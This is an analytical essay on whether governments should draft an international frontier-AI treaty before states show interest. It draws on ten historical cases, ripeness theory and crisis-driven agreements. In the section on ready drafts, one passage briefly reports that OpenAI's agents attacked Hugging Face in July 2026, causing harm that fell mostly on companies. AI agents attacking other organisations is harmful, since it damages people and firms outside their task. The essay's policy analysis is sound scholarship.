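| Criminal court, first attempt | December 1948 | August 1951 | No | No | An Assembly vote for a draft | No | Shelved in 1957 |
| International Criminal Court | August 1989 | 1994 | July 1998 (8 years 11 months) | July 2002 (4 years) | Seventeen sponsors, then an Assembly request | It could open without any single state | Works, without the major powers |
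| Atomic authority (Baruch Plan) | June 1946 | None | No | No | Three governments had agreed to talks | Only in talking | Stalemate by 1948 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | Mid-1955 | October 1956 (2 years 10 months) | July 1957 (9 months) | Western governments; Moscow had refused | Yes, the uranium suppliers | Works, with narrow powers at first |
| CERN | June 1950 | 1952–53 | July 1953 (3 years 1 month) | September 1954 (15 months) | Eleven governments, most offering money | Mostly; Britain was an observer | Works |
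| Trade organisation | Late 1945 | 1946 | March 1948 (about 2 years 3 months) | Never | The American and British governments | The US president, but not Congress | Replaced by a provisional agreement |
| Nuclear test ban | 1993 | By August 1996 | September 1996 (about 3 years) | Not yet | Assembly sponsors, including the United States and India | Some, and India later refused | Monitoring works, ban not in force |
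| Biological weapons protocol | 1991 | March 2001 | No | No | All members of the 1972 convention | Yes, but on conflicting terms | Abandoned in 2001 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2019 | By December 2023 | May 2024 (4 years 8 months) | Needs five ratifications | The Council's member states | No single state was indispensable | Signed, with no limits on frontier models |
| Shanghai AI organisation | July 2025 | By July 2026 | July 2026 (just under a year) | Ratification under way | China; others said little in public | Yes, China as sponsor | Still being set up |

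Seven of the ten proposals led to a text that states adopted or signed, with a median time of about three years from proposal to adoption or signature. Speed did not reliably predict success. The trade charter reached that stage faster than the treaties for CERN or the atomic agency, but it never took effect.

The claim that states should show interest first is ambiguous, because "first" can mean before experts draft a treaty, before states negotiate it, or before states adopt it.

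### Before experts write a draft

If this version requires interest from every major state, the atomic agency counts against it, because the United States, Britain and Canada started drafting in 1954 after the Soviet Union had refused. CERN also counts against it, because physicists were designing the laboratory when governments had pledged only about $10,000. The Rome Statute counts against it less strongly. The General Assembly had asked the International Law Commission for a draft, but some states that discussed the draft in 1995 had not yet decided whether they wanted a court.

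A weaker version of the claim fits all nine cases where someone wrote a full text, because in each one at least one government, or an assembly of governments, already backed the institution. That could mean that a draft needs an official sponsor to make progress. It could also mean that drafts without a sponsor leave so little trace that nobody includes them in comparisons like this.

Fifteen governments took one month in Geneva to write the first statute of the failed court of the 1950s, which is the best example for people who think early drafting is a waste. If a draft takes so little time, it seems excessive to demand broad support before anyone starts.

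### Before states negotiate

The claim that states must show interest before a treaty is drafted is true almost by definition, because governments don't send delegates to a negotiation that none of them wants. The claim is worth testing only if it specifies whose interest must come first and what they must be interested in.

If all the major powers must show interest first, the IAEA is again a counterexample, since the Soviet Union joined the drafting group long after the Western governments had started. Britain was only an observer at CERN for most of the time other governments were working on the convention. If only the states the institution cannot do without must show interest, the successful institutions fit much better. The uranium suppliers wanted an atomic agency, and most of the countries that would pay for CERN had already signed an agreement and offered contributions.

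The trade charter, the test ban and the biological weapons protocol are consistent with this narrower claim, but they show that interest in negotiating doesn't guarantee that states will agree on a treaty or join it. The United States wanted all three negotiations but didn't become a party to any of the texts. Unanimous support for the biological weapons talks also hid a conflict over export controls.

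### Before states adopt a treaty

The Rome Statute is the clearest case against this version. The Rome conference adopted it over American and Chinese objections, and the International Criminal Court opened four years later. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty over India's objection, but that treaty is still not in force.

Part of the difference is that only the test ban named states that had to ratify it. The rest comes from the treaties' purposes. A court can do some of its work without the major powers, but a test ban achieves much less if the countries most likely to test don't join.

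Adoption also comes too early to measure the interest that matters most, which is that of Congress. A treaty that the American president wants can still fail to win over Congress years later, as the trade charter and the test ban did.

### The case for waiting

William Zartman, who defined prenegotiation as the stage before governments agree to talk, is better known for his theory of ripeness. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) argues that even a good proposal cannot succeed until the parties are ready for it. He contrasts this with the view that negotiations succeed when the parties have the right proposal.

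He thinks a conflict is ripe when two conditions hold. The first is a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither side can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally. The second is a way out, which requires each side to believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other is willing to look for one, even if neither has a particular solution in mind. Both conditions depend on what the parties believe, so a government that doesn't see it is stuck does not meet the first, however obvious the deadlock may be to outsiders.

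Ripeness is necessary for serious talks but does not guarantee them, as Pruitt (2015) also stresses in restating the theory. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps because it suggests that the pain could suddenly get worse.

One of Zartman's main examples is the work of Chester Crocker, an American diplomat who spent years trying to mediate an agreement under which Cuban troops would leave Angola and South African troops would leave Namibia. Then the fighting in southern Angola reached a stalemate in 1987 and 1988, and in May 1988 Crocker was able to bring Angola, Cuba and South Africa together in London.

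By this standard, a treaty to limit frontier AI does not look ripe. A government that thinks it is winning a race is not in a stalemate, and Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. President Trump also told the UN in September that the United States would encourage AI and not rein it in, which suggests that he is not looking for a way out.

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* draws a parallel with the naval arms race, which continued for four years after the First World War despite its cost and the good arguments against it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Better treaty drafting in 1919 would probably have made no difference.

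Drafting a text early may also do damage. Governments that have criticised a clause in public may find it embarrassing to accept it later. Opponents can point to a technical gap and ask for a delay until it is filled, as the General Assembly did when it made the criminal court wait for a definition of aggression. An AI treaty would be easy to delay this way because proposed computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. A reluctant government could call for further study of the right number for years without ever opposing the treaty.

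Crocker advised that when the time is not yet ripe for negotiation, people should offer fresh ideas but keep them loose, and settle basic principles before getting into details. Drafting a treaty with annotated articles and numerical limits at that stage does roughly the opposite.

### How well ripeness fits new institutions

Ripeness theory was developed for wars, usually between two sides. Pruitt notes that it treats the two opponents as a single unit, which is either ripe or not. Founding an institution involves dozens of governments, many of which have no quarrel with each other. Pruitt's earlier work, as Zartman describes it, is easier to apply here because it allows parties to become willing for different reasons and at different times. The Soviet Union and the countries that wanted reactors came to accept the atomic agency in much that way.

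CERN is harder to explain, because its founders were not in a painful deadlock. They wanted an accelerator that none of them would pay for alone. Zartman allows for such cases, which he calls mutually enticing opportunities, but he had found few that opened peace talks. They may be more common when an institution shares something valuable, as CERN did with its accelerator and the atomic agency did with materials and training. States might not need a stalemate to create an AI body that shared computing power, but they probably would to create one that restricted the training of AI models.

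Several scholars object that ripeness is circular, since people tend to call a moment ripe after talks have succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look beforehand at what leaders say about their losses and about the other side's willingness to deal. That is a fair answer for a war with casualty figures and public statements, but it is less clear what would count as pain in a race to build AI. One sign might be officials saying that they can no longer control their own systems, or that their lead has brought them no security, but few have said so publicly.

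Zartman admits that if parties negotiate only when they are hurting, as the theory holds, preventive diplomacy has poor prospects and one way to ripen a conflict is to make it worse. For frontier AI, governments might not negotiate until after the accident that the treaty was meant to prevent. More hopefully, South Africa's negotiations between 1990 and 1994 began because both sides feared a catastrophe that had not yet happened. But the negotiators had lived with the conflict for decades and could picture how it might end.

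People who want an early draft can even find support in the theory. Zartman writes that when parties finally feel stuck, they take up proposals "that usually have been in the air for a long time", which means someone must have made those proposals earlier. In *The Timing of Peace Initiatives*, Zartman (2001) adds that a ripe moment can pass quickly if nobody acts on it, and that the lack of one does not excuse outsiders for doing nothing.

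So ripeness is a much better argument against expecting a treaty soon than against preparing for one. People still disagree about how detailed the preparation should be.

### The case for drafting early

*Pre-Negotiation Phase* (1984), a summary of Harold Saunders's chapter on the stages before negotiation, lists three things each party must believe before it commits itself: that the present situation no longer serves its interests, that the substance of a fair settlement is available, and that the balance of forces would permit such a settlement. The second belief is difficult to form without written terms. A finance ministry, for example, needs a specific proposal, such as letting inspectors into a data centre on twenty-four hours' notice, before it can estimate the cost of "verification".

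Governments decided to join the provisional stage of CERN without a convention in front of them, so someone who prefers to wait before drafting could argue that a short outline is enough to gauge interest. But CERN required only small sums and imposed no restrictions. The more a treaty demands, the more its details affect whether a government can accept it.

Another argument for starting early is that states may bargain more fairly before they know who will gain. Political scientists call this bargaining behind a veil of uncertainty. Suppose a treaty would leave the country that leads in AI 10 units worse off and the country in second place 15 units better off. If each country thinks it has an even chance of leading, each expects to gain 2.5 units (half of 15 minus half of 10), so both should sign. If one country thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of leading, it expects to lose 5 units and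 refuses. In this example, a country expects to lose from the treaty if it puts its chance of leading above 60 per cent.

On this argument, the best time to negotiate has partly passed, because the United States knows it is ahead and Finke expects governments' incentives to depend heavily on the size of the gap. Some uncertainty remains, though. The United States could still lose its seven-month lead, and no country knows which of them would suffer most from a serious loss of control.

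Uncertainty is not always enough to secure a deal either. States wrote rules for mining the deep seabed long before commercial mining was possible there, and the United States still stayed out. A deal can also be possible when everyone knows who leads. In the example, the treaty still produces a total gain of 5 units, so the country in second place could give the leader 12 units and both would be better off. This compensation need not be money. The United States could have set up a satellite communications system alone in the 1960s, but it accepted an international organisation, Intelsat, in which votes depended on use of the system. A leading AI power might value an offer of extra votes more than an early start to the talks.

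### Whether treaties can keep up

AI companies can build faster than governments usually negotiate. Finke, using Epoch AI's figures, gives twelve months as the fastest planned construction time for a frontier data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the median case in the table, states took three years to go from proposal to adopted text. Only the Shanghai organisation's founders moved at a pace similar to the companies', and, judging by its published functions, they did not have to agree on any limits.

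Construction time is a crude measure because it does not predict how capable the next model will be, but it does show how quickly an inspection agency's list of sites could go out of date. People who favour early drafting see this as a reason to finish the slow legal work before governments are ready. But a text written early will also become dated. An early AI treaty could be as flexible as CERN's convention was about its main machine if it specified who sets thresholds without stating the thresholds themselves, although some governments will not sign until they know what the thresholds are.

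### A ready draft in a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for preparing texts in advance. They expect a crisis to move states to act where persuasion has failed. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has little reason to restrain them, so they think lasting international rules may come only when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the burden of coordinating.

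Past crises have made agreements possible. According to Chatham House, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to host the talks. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments gave the G20 a larger role and tightened banking rules. These opportunities pass as attention moves on and interest groups regroup. Leaders in a hurry also tend to use existing institutions because they have no time to create new ones.

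The COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to comparable reform, although it killed far more people. Governments disagreed about the origin of the virus and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate them. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, the public trusts experts in the affected field, and a coordinating body already exists.

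An AI accident could easily harm one side more than the other. If a Chinese model damaged American power stations, or the reverse, the victim might see it as an attack rather than a shared problem. Zartman similarly warns that pressure in peace talks can make a party think worse of its opponent and resist harder.

For cases where a crisis does help, Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that are ready for governments to use. Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in cooling. American officials had led the drafting of a complete text years earlier, so governments could act fairly quickly once they agreed politically. Negotiators had also met informally alongside the official talks, which let them try out ideas without committing their countries.

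This example is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Kigali amended an existing ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which already had members, meetings and funding. A new AI agency would start with none of these. A powerful government also sponsored the amendment, while the researchers' AI treaties have no such sponsor.

Beyond a draft, the recommendation also calls for states to agree on the main obligations, the language and the general approach to enforcement while the text is still at an early stage. A text that met those conditions would already have considerable state interest behind it. But the same chapter suggests that governments could draft in calm times because they can put off the hardest questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until the treaty is about to take effect. It is difficult to do both. If governments leave those questions open, they will have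 to negotiate them during the emergency, when the draft was supposed to save time.

The argument had a small test after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Complete treaty texts were already available online, but none of the declarations that followed asked governments to negotiate from one. The incident was probably too limited to count as the kind of crisis Chatham House has in mind, since nobody died and the harm fell mostly on companies. Still, it suggests that publishing a draft online is not equivalent to having one in a foreign ministry.

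### Who does the drafting

Besides states and outside experts, the staff of existing international organisations also help create new ones. In a 2012 manuscript of *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2014), Johnson and Urpelainen examined 180 organisations chosen at random from those operating in 2008. States had created only about 65 of them on their own. Staff from other organisations provided support services for the negotiations in about 80 cases and had a real say in the design in about 35.

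In their explanation, states facing a new problem can leave things as they are, design a new body themselves, or ask experienced staff to help. The staff know how such bodies work, but helping takes time, and the new organisation may take over their jobs. States therefore offer them freedom over the design to persuade them to help. This leads to the surprising prediction that when staff prefer the existing arrangements and have a lot to lose, states may have to give them more freedom the more the two sides disagree.

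The main example is the UN programme on AIDS. By 1993 six UN agencies were running separate AIDS programmes, and the countries funding them wanted a single body. When the agencies objected, the donors threatened to cut their funding, but could not do so without losing the people who understood the epidemic and had contacts in the affected countries. So the donors let the six agencies design the new organisation. The agencies gave themselves permanent seats on its board, while governments have to take turns.

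The International Energy Agency shows that a crisis can produce an institution without a ready draft, and that a trained staff may be at least as useful in an emergency as a finished text. Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States and the Netherlands in late 1973. The OECD, an organisation of rich countries, controlled a stock of oil but could not release it without unanimous consent, which France and Britain withheld. Between March and November 1974, representatives of seventeen member states and the OECD's staff worked out a new agency. They had no draft treaty to start from, but they had people who knew how oil stocks worked and a clear idea of which rule had failed.

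Staff can also get too far ahead of governments by presenting a text early. In 1980, officials of the UN Environment Programme gave Caribbean countries a plan of more than sixty projects against marine pollution. Most of the countries adopted a revised version. But the Reagan administration in the United States, the region's most powerful state, thought the officials were overreaching. It cut its contributions to the programme and weakened the convention that followed in 1983, which lacked the specific targets the officials had wanted.

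For AI, the obvious candidates are officials at the UN and the International Telecommunication Union. They know how to run an organisation, but companies and national institutes hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, so states might have less reason to give these officials freedom. The theory also does not apply where opponents can block a new body, and they probably could block any agency that needs access to American developers. The sample contains only organisations that existed in 2008, so it cannot show whether help from staff makes a proposal more likely to succeed.

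In Duck of Minerva's *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, Tana Johnson reports that international bodies designed with staff help are less likely to give governments vetoes and other formal controls. She includes the climate panel, a slightly awkward example because governments approve its summaries line by line. Johnson also points out in *An Abdication of Global Governance?* that international institutions change slowly and rarely dissolve, which is a reason to be careful with drafts adopted in an emergency. The provisional trade agreement of 1948 lasted forty-seven years, and a hurried AI agency could last as long with a definition that made sense for one generation of models.

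### Weak evidence for both sides

The ten cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. They include famous failures and successes, chosen by people who already knew how each one ended. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. The Americans proposed a modest atomic agency partly because the ambitious one had failed, and the Rome negotiators knew what had happened to the earlier court.

A more basic problem is that all ten institutions in the table had some official interest behind them when drafting began, so the presence of interest cannot explain why some worked and others did not. To test whether interest is necessary, a researcher would have to check whether any drafts that no government had asked for became treaties. No government asked for the AI drafts written since 2023, but they are far too recent to judge.

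It is also easy to infer a state's early interest from what it did later. Britain's gifts to CERN look like early steps toward membership because Britain joined. If it had stayed out, the same payments might look like a polite way of declining to join. India sponsored the resolution calling for test-ban talks, which would seem strong evidence of interest if India had not later rejected the treaty. The column on indispensable states has the same weakness, since failure often revealed which states were indispensable.

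A better test would record what governments do before the outcome is known. Researchers could list every new institution proposed at the UN over several years, note who sponsored each one and what they offered, and check the outcomes ten or twenty years later. Governments' acts in late 2026 could be the first entries. The findings would come too late to help anyone who has to decide in 2027.

### Middle courses

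Governments that aren't ready to negotiate a treaty can start with a feasibility study, which costs little and doesn't commit them to anything. The Council of Europe's study took fifteen months. A study can establish what existing law covers and what inspectors could check. It is much less useful for finding out what governments would accept, because experts usually write it. Governments can also use a study to put off dealing with a difficult subject.

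An options paper compares two or three designs. For frontier AI, these might be a body that collects incident reports, a body that sets testing standards, and an agency that inspects data centres. For each, the paper would describe what members would give up, what it would cost, and which states would have to join. It would contain no treaty articles, so there would be no wording to dispute. The officers of the Rome conference tested ideas with a paper of this kind, but they already had delegates assembled to respond to it. A paper without specific recipients will probably get few responses.

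A committee of states that decides only whether to proceed would supply those delegates. The 1995 committee on the criminal court met for less than four weeks in total and let governments argue about the expert draft without negotiating over it. States spent two and a half years on a similar stage for the high-seas treaty, and that would be a long time for AI.

Such a committee would also produce better evidence of interest than another joint statement, provided it asked each government what it wants the institution to do, which of the other governments' demands it would refuse, and what its legislature would have to approve. The United States might not attend, or might attend to stop the process. Even then, the committee could find out how many governments would want an institution without the United States, and which of the possible jobs would make sense for one.
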